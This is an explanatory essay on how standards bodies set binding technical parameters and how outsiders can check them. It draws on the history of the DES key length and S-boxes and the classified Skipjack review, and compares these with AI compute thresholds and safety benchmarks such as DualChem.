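# How Standards Bodies Set Mandatory Technical Parameters for AI Safety, and Who Can Check Them

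## What a mandatory technical parameter is and how it becomes binding

A technical parameter is a specific number, constant, test or threshold that a standard or rule fixes and that users may not change. In cryptography, a typical parameter is the length of a key. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government published in 1977, fixed its key at 56 bits. An attacker with no better method can try all 2^56 possible keys, about 7.2 × 10^16, and each additional bit would double the work. In AI law, the best-known parameter is a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, counted over all of a model's training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties.

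Standards bodies often adopt parameters in groups, called parameter sets. For an AI benchmark, the parameter set consists of the questions, the scoring rule and the threshold score.

Somebody has to choose these numbers, and most people who depend on them cannot judge the choice. Cryptographers have argued about this for fifty years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988, writes US civilian cryptography standards. It works with the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's communications but also breaks foreign ones, and so could benefit from a standard with a hidden flaw. AI rules are much newer, and their parameters come from a more mixed group: legislatures, intelligence agencies, private associations and, in some proposals, the AI companies themselves.

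### How a number comes to bind people

The clearest example of a binding technical standard is the Federal Information Processing Standard, or FIPS. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Commerce prescribes standards for federal information systems based on NIST's work. The Secretary must make them "compulsory and binding" as far as efficiency or security requires, and must always make minimum security requirements binding. Contractors who run systems for an agency must also comply. An agency may adopt stricter rules than the FIPS but not looser ones. Agency heads could once waive a FIPS, but NIST notes that the current statute contains no waiver provision. The President may modify or disapprove a standard but may not delegate that power. Systems that handle national security information are exempt from the FIPS and have their own rules.

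FIPS are legally binding only for federal systems, but banks and phone makers mostly follow them anyway. The financial industry adopted DES as an American national standard in 1981, according to NIST's description of how it develops cryptographic standards (2016). DES's successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard, became the preferred cipher for wireless networks, and the engineers who maintain the internet's protocols made it mandatory to implement in version 1.2 of TLS, which secures web connections. Government purchasing also encourages adoption. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the Brooks Act of 1965 gave the Bureau responsibility for federal procurement standards in information technology, and the government encourages agencies to cite FIPS when they buy. A vendor with both public and private customers has good reason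 to build one product for both, so parameters set for federal systems also end up in the phones nearly everyone carries.

A legislature can also write the number into the law itself, as the EU did with its threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The duty then falls directly on developers, and changing the number takes further law-making, whereas a standards body would issue a new edition of its standard.

Europe also has a softer instrument, the harmonised standard. The European Commission requests it from private associations with a public mandate, chiefly CEN and CENELEC. Once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard, a firm that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. The standard is not mandatory, but a firm that ignores it must show by some other means that it meets the legal requirement. Few firms will want to do this, because it is usually slower, more expensive and less certain.

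The legally weakest instrument is an invitation, in which a government asks developers to submit their models to a test but sets no penalty for refusing. A developer may still conclude that it cannot refuse if it wants government contracts or fears what the government might do next. The parameter remains voluntary in law, so any claim that developers were pressured to meet it needs separate evidence.

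### NIST's ordinary procedure and the role of the NSA

NIST starts work on a Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) when a statute or the executive directs it to, or when it sees a need that no acceptable voluntary standard meets. *Procedures for Developing FIPS (Federal Information Processing Standards) Publications* describes the usual steps, though NIST warns that the steps and their order may vary.

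1. NIST announces its intention in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, and takes comments, typically for 30 to 90 days.
2. A second notice summarises the comments, links to the originals and lays out the process: whether NIST will accept candidate algorithms, for instance, and how it and others will evaluate them.
3. NIST publishes a draft and takes comments again. For a new cryptographic FIPS, NIST has promised at least 90 days.
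4. NIST posts the comments, responds to them and gives a reason for every substantive change. If the changes are large it may issue another draft.
5. The NIST Director approves the text and sends it to the Secretary of Commerce, who under the U.S. Code has six months to decide.
6. A final notice announces the standard. NIST reviews it at least every five years and may then keep, revise or withdraw it.

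The most useful promise for an outside checker is in the 2016 document, which requires specifications of new algorithms to come with a design rationale (the published reasons for each choice), including where any constants came from. NIST also promised to release significant analyses it receives, as far as the law allows. NIST adopted these rules after a formal review of its own process, with public comment rounds in 2014 and 2015 and a separate examination by a panel of outside experts.

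NIST has a lighter process for its Special Publications, which need only 30 days of comment, with no notice in the Federal Register and no signature from the Secretary. These documents are formally guidelines, but NIST uses them to specify random bit generators, on which the secrecy of keys depends, so even important parameters can be set with fewer checks.

The U.S. Code's *Computer standards program* requires NIST to consult the NSA, along with the Departments of Defense and Energy, the White House budget office and others. The stated aims are to improve security, avoid duplicated effort and keep civilian standards complementary with those for national security systems. The statute also requires NIST to let the public comment. A federal advisory board reviews proposed standards, and the U.S. Code reserves at least one seat on the board for the NSA.

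In practice, NIST goes further than the statute requires. It has a memorandum of understanding with the NSA, and their technical staff meet every month. NSA employees may co-write standards, comment on drafts or submit algorithms. NIST says it will publicly acknowledge any contribution that significantly affects a standard, but the law forbids it to name some NSA staff, so the record may credit only the agency. NIST posts comments that the NSA files during a public comment period on its website with everyone else's, but it promises only to consider and acknowledge remarks made at the monthly meetings.

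The statute does not give the NSA a veto when NIST consults it. NIST says it decides independently, but concedes a "possibility for tension" between its mission and those of intelligence and law enforcement agencies. The NSA has approved a subset of NIST's algorithms for protecting information up to Top Secret, so it has a stake in their strength. This is only a limited reason for trust, because the NSA would have little reason to worry about a weakness that only it could exploit. NIST's independence depends on whether its own staff can spot a bad suggestion, and NIST calls in-house expertise essential for this.

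### Soundness, honesty and compliance

Arguments about parameters go wrong when people answer one question with evidence that belongs to another. It helps to keep three apart:

- **Soundness:** does the parameter do its job? For a key length, this means asking whether an attacker can afford the search. For a compute threshold, it means asking whether the line separates the models that need extra duties from those that do not.
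- **Honesty:** did the people who chose the parameter choose it for the reasons they gave?
- **Compliance:** does a given product, or a given developer, meet the parameter?

People can choose a parameter honestly and still get an unsound one, because they made a mistake or because computers got faster. A dishonestly chosen parameter can also look sound for years, because it may contain a back door, a hidden weakness that lets whoever knows a secret defeat the design. A well-made back door leaves the design strong against everyone else. If outside experts attack a standard and fail, they therefore learn something about whether it is sound but little about whether it was chosen honestly. Evidence of honesty has to come from elsewhere, mainly from a record of where each constant came from, showing that the choosers had little room to pick a convenient one.

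Most official testing checks compliance. NIST's *Announcing Issuance of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140-3* (2019) gave notice of the current security requirements for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that does the encrypting. One basic check of such a module is to feed it known inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones. A module that implements a 56-bit cipher perfectly would pass this check, and its certificate would be accurate, but an attacker with a machine that tries 10^12 keys a second could still run through every key in about 20 hours.

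The result is worse when the constant is rigged, because product testing enforces whatever constant the standard specifies. A module that uses the rigged constant exactly as printed produces the expected outputs and passes, even though it contains a back door. If an engineer substitutes a safe constant, the outputs differ and the module fails.

The same holds for AI. An auditor may add up the compute used in a developer's training runs, get 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and correctly report that the model falls below the European threshold of 10^25. The audit doesn't show whether 10^25 is a good threshold or why legislators chose it instead of 10^24.

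### Why bodies keep parameters secret, and what it costs

Checking soundness or honesty takes information, and the people who set parameters sometimes have respectable grounds for withholding it.

One of these grounds applies only to tests. If a benchmark's questions circulate online, they may end up in a language model's training data, and the model then scores well because it has seen the answers. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI, a private company, built with NIST's AI centre. The centre was formerly called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so the makers withheld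 the data. A model with internet access can also look up answers during a test. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reported that CAISI's draft guidance on benchmarks identified whether to allow such access as a particularly consequential decision.

This argument is strong for test questions but has almost no force for constants such as a cipher's key length, because knowing the key length in advance doesn't help anyone make a weak cipher look strong.

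The other defence of secrecy, that a published method can help attackers, applies to both fields. A codebreaking agency may pick a constant because it resists an attack that nobody else has found, and explaining the choice would reveal the attack. In AI, the test material itself could help attackers. The topics of DualChem's 600 questions include synthesis procedures that could yield a useful substance or a harmful one, and a full set of expert answers could serve as a partial manual. The same concern applies to US Executive Order 14409, which labels a model a "covered frontier model" if it passes a classified threshold of cyber capability.

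The main drawback of keeping the questions secret is that outsiders cannot find errors in the test. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on DualChem and reported accuracy of roughly 50% in general and 67% for the best. Without the questions, outsiders cannot tell whether the best model got a third of them wrong because of its own limits or because of mistakes in the answer key. Scale says that experts curated the questions and doctoral-level evaluators reviewed them, which is some reassurance, but this is Scale's own account. Secrecy also damages trust because people cannot judge whether the reason for it is good when that reason is itself secret.

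In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026), who set up the NIST centre and now runs a company called Axiomatic AI, argues for safety benchmarks that are "public and interpretable". He warns of a widening gap between what AI systems can do and anyone's capacity to check them. He contrasts this with mathematics, where an OpenAI system had just produced new results with proofs that others could verify.

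For tests, the keeper can compromise by hiding the questions and publishing everything else, including what the test is meant to measure, how it is scored and where the threshold lies. This addresses most of the concern about contamination and lets critics challenge the design, though they still have to trust the keeper about the questions. The compromise helps less when the threshold itself is classified.

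### Competitions for AI safety parameters: none found by November 2026

The public competition is the most demanding form of openness in cryptography. As NIST describes it, the agency publishes requirements and selection criteria for comment, then invites designs from anyone in the world. Researchers attack one another's candidates over several rounds. NIST publishes its reasons for each cut, usually narrows the field to about five finalists, and puts the winner through the normal FIPS or Special Publication process. It considers competitions slow and expensive, and most useful where experts have not yet agreed on an approach. Experts do not yet seem to agree on how to test for dangerous AI capabilities.

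A search of NIST's announcements and American news coverage up to late November 2026 found no government standards body that had run such a competition for an AI safety parameter. The search did not cover standards bodies in other countries, which may have done so.

Several programmes come close to this. In July 2026 NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation, which it describes as volunteer testing on blind data. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that outsiders may submit datasets with evaluation tasks, or models for testing, and that NIST keeps the test data out of training. This is a kind of open call, but its first tasks concern image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and its results are not binding. In March 2026 the Department of War and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence sought proposals for benchmarks "resistant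 to gaming", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals*. Their notice was a procurement addressed to vendors and meant to serve the government's own missions. DualChem came out of a partnership with one company.

NIST's other AI work in this area is guidance. The benchmark draft that Smith reported was open for comment until 31 March 2026. On 24 November, NIST's AI centre released another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments due by 22 February. "SI" stands for super intelligence, and "uplift" means the help a model gives beyond what the user already knows. NIST also prepares "zero drafts" on AI testing, which it plans to give to a private standards organisation as proposals for voluntary standards.

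OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as the most promising basis for shared capability thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values for better prediction. It is attractive because it is a single number, and OpenAI says it has published its own progress on it. But the number depends heavily on which text the model has to predict, so whoever picks the text would be setting the parameter. OpenAI is also one of the companies that the threshold would bind.

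## The Data Encryption Standard and its secret design criteria

When the National Bureau of Standards (NBS) started a computer security project in 1972, it wanted a cipher for sensitive but unclassified government data and had few experts to consult. It counted fewer than 50 cryptographic researchers outside the NSA. Only a few universities taught elementary courses, and the field had no professional society. Ruth Davis, who ran the Bureau's computer institute, asked the NSA to help evaluate candidates, a step the law has since made mandatory.

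According to NIST's own short history, *Data Encryption Standard*, NBS published a call for algorithms on 15 May 1973 and received many replies, but no design met its criteria. IBM, which had developed a family of ciphers mainly for financial customers, submitted one after a second call in August 1974. With the NSA's help, NBS judged it the only acceptable submission. NBS printed the full specification in the Federal Register on 17 March 1975, held two workshops in 1976, and issued the cipher in 1977 as FIPS 46, the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

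DES is a reworking of an earlier IBM cipher, Lucifer. The version of Lucifer described in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (Biham and Shamir, 1993) had a 128-bit key, while the DES key has 56 bits. DES contains eight lookup tables, called S-boxes, and neither IBM nor the NSA would explain how IBM had chosen their contents. Critics objected to both the short key and the unexplained tables, and the two objections had very different outcomes.

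### What an S-box does

DES encrypts 64 bits at a time. It splits them into two halves and works through sixteen rounds. Each round expands the right half from 32 bits to 48 by repeating some bits, then combines the result with 48 bits of the key by exclusive-or (XOR), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. Each of the eight S-boxes then takes six of the 48 bits and returns four. The round shuffles the resulting 32 bits, XORs them into the left half and swaps the halves.

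An S-box is a table of 4 rows and 16 columns. The first and last of the six input bits select the row, and the middle four select the column. Suppose 011011 enters the first S-box. The first and last bits, 01, select the second row, and the middle bits, 1101, select the fourteenth column, where the entry is 5, or 0101 in binary. If one input bit changes and the input becomes 011001, the output is 9, or 1001, which differs from 0101 in two bits.

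Apart from the S-boxes, every step in DES only moves bits or XORs them. If the S-boxes did no more than that, each bit of the encrypted message would be an XOR of some message bits and some key bits, and an attacker who knew a message or two could find the key by solving simultaneous equations. The cipher's strength therefore depends heavily on the contents of the eight S-box tables.

Each row of an S-box contains the numbers 0 to 15 in some order, which allows about 10^53 different tables for each box. A designer who knows an attack unknown to others could search these for a table that seems as jumbled as any other but is vulnerable to that attack. Biham and Shamir later found that putting the same eight tables in a different order could reduce the number of messages their best attack needed from about 2^47 to about 2^38. Someone comparing the two versions in 1976 would have had no obvious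 reason to prefer either.

### The search machine of Diffie and Hellman

Critics could object to the key's length without knowing the secret design criteria. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University circulated drafts of a paper before NBS adopted the standard, and published it in June 1977. They proposed a machine with a million chips working in parallel, each testing one key every microsecond. At 10^12 keys a second, it would search all 2^56 keys in about 20 hours, which they rounded to a day.

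They estimated that the machine would cost $20 million and that each key would cost $5,000. Spread over five years, $20 million comes to about $11,000 a day. A full search would take a day but succeed halfway through on average, so each key would cost half the daily amount, which is roughly their $5,000 estimate.

Governments had $20 million to spend on such a machine, though few criminals did. Hellman also argued that the cost of computation was falling tenfold every five years, which would bring the price of the machine down to $200,000 and the cost of finding each key to $50 within a decade. A longer key would have been a simple defence. With 64 bits, a complete search on the same machine would have taken 256 times as long, or about seven months. DES users already entered 64 bits, but eight of them served only to detect errors.

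The officials disputed the estimate. The cr.yp.to blog's *NSA, NIST, and post-quantum cryptography* (2022), by the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, quotes an NSA reply that a search would take "something like 91 years" rather than one day, more than 30,000 times as long. Bernstein wrote the post to announce a lawsuit against the US government, so he is not neutral, but he quotes both sides' figures. Walter Tuchman, who led the DES work at IBM, thought the machine would cost about ten times what Hellman claimed, could not be ready before 1981, and would probably not work.

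NBS also argued that DES was adequate for its expected life, and said it would review the standard every five years. Its staff reported that Motorola expected a more complex chip to delay production by about two years, and that Collins Radio could not make its high-speed chip with a longer key. NBS added that anyone who needed more security could encrypt a message several times with different keys. The critics answered that encrypted data might stay sensitive for longer than five years, and that a standard becomes very hard to change once everybody has bought equipment for it.

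### What the 1976 workshops could examine

The task of the first workshop, which NIST dates to 30 and 31 August 1976, was to design a key-search machine. The National Bureau of Standards heard a forecast there that logic chips would grow from about 3,000 gates in 1975 to about 250,000 in 1981. That is faster than the rate Hellman assumed, although chip density is not the same as the cost of computation. Even so, one estimate from the workshop was that a machine that could search every key in about 20 hours would cost at least $72 million and not be ready until 1990.

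Forty-two people attended the second workshop, on 21 and 22 September, which dealt with the mathematics. *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) records much of the argument speaker by speaker. Participants had the complete algorithm, including every entry in the S-boxes. John Scantlin of Lexar, a company that planned to use DES for large money transfers, asked how IBM had chosen the S-boxes. Tuchman replied that IBM had used classified design principles without knowing it, and had discovered this while seeking approval to export the cipher. The NSA had asked IBM not to reveal the principles.

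IBM's failed attacks on DES were also secret. Tuchman said the company had spent 17 man-years analysing DES without finding a shortcut, but the NSA had asked it not to release details of anything it had tried. Participants had to take the amount and quality of the testing on trust.

Neil Sloane of Bell Labs saw regularities in the S-boxes and wanted NBS to replace them with random ones. His colleague Robert Morris thought that well-designed S-boxes must be better than random ones, but said he was shocked by the refusal to discuss the design. Julian Bigelow, the chairman, considered the design principles irrelevant because the algorithm was fully public, and thought it foolish to entertain the idea of a trap door, as a back door was then called.

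Bigelow's argument covers implementation but not verification. A complete specification lets a manufacturer build a correct chip, but it doesn't explain why the designers chose one table over another. Scantlin complained that his company knew how the algorithm worked but not why. Branstad and colleagues conceded in their summary that independent verification would be easier if the criteria were public. NBS staff invited the critics to point to a fault in the S-boxes. The request was reasonable, but it was hard to meet without the reasons for the design or a record of the attacks that had failed.

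Lexar did find one small shortcut. Flipping every bit of both the key and the message also flips every bit of the encrypted message. An attacker who has the encryptions of both a message and its bit-flipped version can therefore test two keys with the work of testing one, which roughly halves the search. The participants did not consider a reduction of one or two bits in the effective key length significant, though they would have worried about a reduction of eight to ten.

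Most of them concluded that NBS should adopt DES, that 56 bits were acceptable though 64 would have been better, and that work on a replacement should continue. Some members of the mathematics group vigorously opposed the 56-bit key. Hellman said that DES was probably the best standard available at the time, but wanted the classified material released.

NBS said in its written replies to the demand that design criteria for government cryptography were always classified, and that a standard could do without them if it was useful, explicit and equally open to all manufacturers. In June 1977 the NSA sent comments on a Lexar paper about the S-boxes. Lexar had noticed that changing one input bit always changed at least two output bits, and the NSA confirmed that this was a design criterion but did not explain its purpose. For other patterns, such as heavy redundancy in the fourth S-box, the agency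 replied only that the structure was interesting and that nobody had discovered a weakness in it.

### The Senate committee's review

In late 1977 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which oversees the NSA, began a staff study of allegations that the agency had weakened DES. The staff interviewed people at the NSA, NBS, IBM and elsewhere, and analysed over 200 pages of documents. The study was classified, but the committee released a four-page *Unclassified Summary* (1978).

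The Senate staff could ask about secrets that the workshops could not discuss, though the summary does not show whether they read the S-box criteria themselves. The committee concluded that the NSA "did not tamper with the design" and that IBM had made all the decisions. It also found that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough, and had "indirectly assisted" in developing the S-boxes. Tuchman had said at the workshop that IBM alone was responsible for the algorithm. In the Senate's account, IBM was formally in charge, but the findings support Hellman's suspicion that the pressure for a shorter key came from the NSA.

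The committee said it was in no position to settle scientific arguments about whether the key was long enough. It reported that the overwhelming majority of the scientists it consulted thought DES more than adequate for at least five to ten years, and it advised NBS to watch for advances in computing. It had no calculation of its own for readers of the summary to check. They could not check the findings about tampering either, because the evidence stayed in the classified study.

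The NSA's motive became somewhat clearer decades later, when the agency released parts of an internal history. The historian wrote that the agency gave Tuchman a security clearance and worked jointly with him. In passages quoted on the cr.yp.to blog, the NSA had also asked itself whether a public standard could stop everything except a massive search and yet be "weak enough to still permit an attack". Bernstein treats this as proof that the NSA decided to sabotage the standard. The quoted sentence is a question, so readers have to infer the answer, but a 56-bit key in an otherwise strong cipher fits the description well.

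### The S-boxes after 1990

For more than a decade after DES was adopted, published attacks on the full cipher at best halved the key search. Then Biham and Shamir (1990), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, introduced a method that could be faster than trying every key on versions of DES with up to 15 rounds. They soon extended it to the full 16 rounds.

Differential cryptanalysis uses pairs of messages. The attacker chooses two messages that differ in known positions and has the target machine encrypt both under its secret key, k. Inside a round, the key combines with both messages in the same way, and if we compare the two results the key disappears:

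(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b, where ⊕ stands for XOR.

Because the attacker knows a ⊕ b, they know the difference entering an S-box without knowing the key. S-boxes do not spread differences evenly. If two inputs to the first S-box differ by 110100, only eight of the sixteen possible output differences can occur, and one of these occurs for 8 of the 32 possible pairs, where an even spread would give 2. The attacker links likely differences into a chain through the rounds. Most pairs will not follow the chain, but a pair whose output difference matches the prediction probably did, and the attacker can use such pairs to work out bits of the key.

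The chance of following the whole chain is the product of the chances at each step. The best chain that Biham and Shamir found for DES disturbs three neighbouring S-boxes in every second round, and a pair follows it through each disturbed round with probability 35/8192, or about 1 in 234. Their improved attack needs a pair to follow the chain for only twelve rounds, six of them disturbed. The overall chance is about 1 in 234^6, or 1 in 2^47, so the attack needs about 2^47 chosen messages. An attacker would have to choose more than 10^15 bytes of text and get the target to encrypt them, which is hardly practical.

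The explanation of the S-boxes came from one of the people who designed them. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, wrote that the IBM team had known about differential cryptanalysis since 1974 and had called it the "T attack". He listed the criteria for the S-boxes, including these:

- No single output bit may come close to being an XOR of input bits.
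- Within a row, each of the sixteen possible outputs appears exactly once.
- Two inputs that differ in one bit must give outputs that differ in at least two.
- For any input difference, at most 8 of the 32 pairs may give the same output difference.

The example above, with its 8 pairs in 32, is exactly at the last limit. The criteria and the rules for the shuffling step together force differences to spread, so that most chains disturb at least 1.6 S-boxes per round on average, and each disturbed S-box cuts the attacker's chances by a factor of at least four. This bound does not cover chains that disturb three neighbouring S-boxes in every second round. The designers had seen that too and wrote a separate criterion to make such chains as unlikely as they could. Biham and Shamir later used a chain of this kind.

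According to Coppersmith, the team kept the criteria secret after discussions with the NSA because publishing them would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers and gave the United States an advantage over other countries. He had helped design the cipher and admitted to strong opinions about it, so his account of the motives deserves some caution. Accepting the criteria requires less trust, because anyone can check them against the published tables. Outsiders recovered several of them in the 1970s without learning their purpose.

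The best evidence comes from Biham and Shamir, who had no stake in the design. They tried their attack on versions of DES with random S-boxes and estimated that 97 per cent of such sets could be broken with about a million (2^20) pairs of messages, so Sloane's remedy of using random S-boxes would have badly weakened the cipher. When each row of an S-box had to contain all sixteen numbers in random order, the attacks they found needed between 2^43 and 2^47 pairs, so much of the protection comes from that simple rule.

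The designers had therefore strengthened the S-boxes against an attack that was then secret, rather than weakening them as some had suspected. Accounts differ on who deserves the credit. Coppersmith names IBM, but according to NIST's history, the NSA recommended changes and Tuchman altered the S-boxes to meet a security requirement he had not known about.

The record makes a trap door in the S-boxes look unlikely but does not rule one out. Many tables would satisfy the criteria, and De Meyer and Vaudenay note in *DES S-box Generator* that it is still unknown how IBM generated the ones it used. Coppersmith also refused to tell Biham and Shamir whether differential cryptanalysis was the strongest attack his team had known.

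Another attack, Mitsuru Matsui's linear cryptanalysis, suggests that the designers overlooked something too. It uses XOR equations relating message bits, encrypted bits and key bits that hold slightly more or less than half the time. It needs less text than the differential attack, and the attacker only has to know the messages, not choose them. Coppersmith thought it was still impractical. IBM's criteria helped by limiting how closely any one output bit could resemble an XOR of the inputs. But as far as Coppersmith could remember, the team had no such rule for combinations of output bits, which would have helped more.

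Secrecy also left the designers of other ciphers unaware of the differential attack, and several of their ciphers were broken when Biham and Shamir published it. The attack needed only about 128 chosen messages to break FEAL-8, a Japanese cipher whose makers had presented it as stronger than DES in several respects.

### The key after 1997

A machine eventually ended the dispute over key length. Before that, in 1997, a large network of ordinary computers found a DES key by trying one key after another. William Crowell, the NSA's deputy director, told a congressional hearing that the job had taken 78,000 computers 96 days, and that there was "no brute force solution for law enforcement".

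In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a dedicated machine of the kind Diffie and Hellman had described. According to NIST, the machine's custom chips cost about $130,000 and it took about 4.5 days on average to find a key. The cr.yp.to blog gives $250,000 as the cost of the whole machine. A small organisation could therefore afford an attack that defenders of DES in 1976 had estimated would cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

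In 1997 the cryptographer Michael Wiener estimated that a $1 million machine could find a key every 35 minutes, or for about $13 each if the machine lasted five years. In his post on the cr.yp.to blog, Bernstein extrapolates about $1 a key from Diffie and Hellman's earlier figures and about $30,000 from the NSA's. By this rough comparison, the critics' forecast was too low by a factor of 13, because they expected computing to get cheaper somewhat faster than it did, and the NSA's was too high by a factor of more than 2,000.

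So the critics were right that 56 bits were too few, though no public search succeeded within the five to ten years for which most of the Senate's experts had vouched. Some government may have had a machine that could do it by then, and outsiders could not have known. But the experts' estimate mattered only if somebody replaced the standard on time, and nobody did. NBS had promised reviews every five years, and the reviews kept DES in force. By the 1990s, as Landau describes, banks used it for electronic transfers, civilian satellites relied on it, and a variant protected passwords on UNIX computers.

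In his foreword to the Foundation's book about the machine, Diffie (1998) predicted that people would go on using DES "whatever its shortcomings", because they had invested so much in the equipment. NIST had begun looking for a replacement in 1997, and its 1999 edition of the standard recommended applying DES three times with two or three different keys. DES remained an official standard until 2005.

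## Skipjack and the review of a classified algorithm by outside experts

On 16 April 1993 the White House announced a chip called Clipper, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the government decrypt them when it had legal authority for a wiretap. The chip used Skipjack, a cipher that the NSA had designed and classified as secret. With DES, the government had published the cipher and withheld only the reasons for its S-boxes. It would publish neither the Skipjack cipher nor the reasons for its design, so it invited a few outside experts to examine Skipjack in private and report their findings.

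### How the Clipper chip worked

The plan began in 1992, when AT&T announced a device that encrypted ordinary telephone calls with DES. Blaze (2011), who worked in AT&T's research laboratory at the time, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the government feared criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps. The NSA hurriedly drew up an alternative, and AT&T agreed to switch to it. In return, the government promised to buy a large number of the new phones, at over $1,000 each.

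Two Clipper phones first agreed on an 80-bit session key, which Skipjack used to encrypt the call. Each chip also had to send a 128-bit packet called the Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF. It held three things:

- the session key, encrypted with a key unique to that chip (80 bits)
- the chip's serial number (32 bits)
- a checksum, which the receiving chip used to test whether the packet was valid (16 bits).

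The chip encrypted the whole packet with a "family key" common to all Clipper chips. Investigators with a wiretap order could remove this outer layer and read the serial number. They would then request the two parts of the chip's unique key, one held by NIST and the other by a division of the Treasury. XORing the two parts gave the unique key, which decrypted the session key needed to decrypt the call.

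Keeping Skipjack secret was part of the scheme, because anyone who knew the cipher could build a compatible phone without a working LEAF.

The Department of Commerce approved the scheme in February 1994 as FIPS 185, the Escrowed Encryption Standard. It was voluntary even for federal agencies, which could use DES instead. USACM (1994), the US policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, described the public comments as overwhelmingly negative. Opponents argued that if the tax service adopted the standard, people who wanted to encrypt their electronic returns might have to use it. The published FIPS did not include the information needed to build a device. Manufacturers had to get the specifications, and permission, from the NSA.

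### Five reviewers and five weeks

NIST's acting director sent the invitations. *Critics Belittle Data Security Probe* (Gomes, 1993) reports that NIST asked eleven experts, who had to obtain a security clearance and agree to speak publicly without revealing how the cipher worked. Six declined. The five who accepted were Ernest Brickell of Sandia National Laboratories, Dorothy Denning of Georgetown University, Stephen Kent of BBN Communications, David Maher of AT&T and Walter Tuchman of Amperif, who had led the DES work at IBM. They were well qualified, but at least one had an interest in the outcome. AT&T planned to sell the Clipper phone, and Maher kept working on the chip's use in it during the review.

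The panel met at a research centre in Maryland from 21 to 23 June, split up to work on separate tasks, met again from 19 to 21 July and published an interim report on 28 July. That report, *SKIPJACK Review* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993), describes access that the DES workshops of 1976 did not have. Skipjack's designer gave the panel the complete algorithm, the reason for each feature and the history of the design. The head of the NSA's evaluation team explained how his staff had tried to break it. Kent, who already knew some of the NSA's ciphers for classified data, compared Skipjack with them. Denning worked at the NSA on tests that incorporated suggestions from Martin Hellman, the leading critic of DES.

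### What the panel tested

The panel first concluded that there was no significant risk of Skipjack being broken by exhaustive search in the next 30 to 40 years, and it needed no secret information to do so. Skipjack's key is 24 bits longer than that of DES, so an exhaustive search takes 2^24 times as much work. If the cost of computing halves every 18 months, breaking Skipjack would cost as much after 36 years as breaking DES did in 1993. The arithmetic is right, but DES was a poor basis for comparison. The panel chose it because nobody had demonstrated that they could break it, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine did so five years later.

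The panel also ran statistical tests on a Cray supercomputer at the NSA, since the output of a good cipher should look random. The *Appendix (in LaTex) to SKIPJACK Review, Interim Report* (1993) gives the results. In one test the panel encrypted 10,000 random messages under one key, picked 8 of the 64 output bits, and checked whether all 256 possible patterns appeared about equally often. Random data would fail this check 1 per cent of the time. Over 10,000 repetitions with different keys and bits, Skipjack failed 0.87 per cent of the time. The panel used similar tests to look for links between the key and the output, or for traces of a small change in the message, and found none.

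In another test, the panel used each output as the next key until the sequence entered a loop. For a random function on N keys, the average loop length is √(πN/8). In 1,000 trials with 2^40 keys, the average was 646,605 steps, compared with an expected 657,098. The panel had time for only one trial with 2^56 keys and tried nothing larger, although Skipjack has 2^80 keys.

Tests like these catch crude flaws but provide little evidence about a back door, because anyone who built one would make sure that the output still looked random. To find a subtler weakness, the reviewers had to study the cipher's structure. Denning analysed its resistance to differential cryptanalysis, the method that Biham and Shamir had used against DES, and the panel concluded that such an attack would be no faster than trying every key. The panel also found that Skipjack lacked the bit-flipping symmetry of DES.

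For the rest of its review, the panel relied on the NSA. A full evaluation would have taken many man-years, so the reviewers "concentrated on reviewing NSA's design and evaluation process". They learned that Skipjack's initial design dated from 1987, that some of its techniques were more than forty years old, and that dozens of NSA evaluators had tried to break it, many of them for at least a year. The head of that team told them he believed only brute force would work. The panel's second conclusion was that there was "no significant risk" of a shortcut attack. Its third was that Skipjack's strength did not depend on secrecy, although the cipher had to stay classified to protect law enforcement and national security.

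### The objections of 1993

The critics' main worry was that the NSA might have hidden a trap door in Skipjack, but the panel's best evidence against a shortcut came from the NSA itself. The agency's account of its years of failed attacks was strong evidence only if the agency was honest. The designer's explanations were harder to fake because the reviewers could compare them with the algorithm, but five weeks left little time for this.

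An unsigned comment circulated on a mailing list that June, *Re: technical review of the Slipjack algorithm*, asked whether any of the five reviewers was a cryptanalyst, someone who breaks ciphers. The question was fair, since breaking ciphers takes different habits of mind from designing them or building systems around them.

Outsiders could not repeat the work either. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a civil liberties group, objected that public cryptographers could not assess the strength of a classified algorithm. USACM called the review "limited in scope" but reported that the reviewers were satisfied. The USACM report was hardly independent of the review, because two of the reviewers sat on the group that wrote it.

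Jim Bidzos, whose company RSA Data Security sold a rival form of encryption, told Gomes that the panel would see only part of the system, and that there were "a million other places" to intercept messages, such as the hardware. The panel agreed in its interim report that users' security depends on the whole system, including the stored keys and the LEAF, and promised a final report on these once the designers had finished the escrow arrangements. USACM was still citing the interim report when it described the panel's findings in June 1994, four months after the government had approved the standard.

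### Blaze's finding about the key-recovery field

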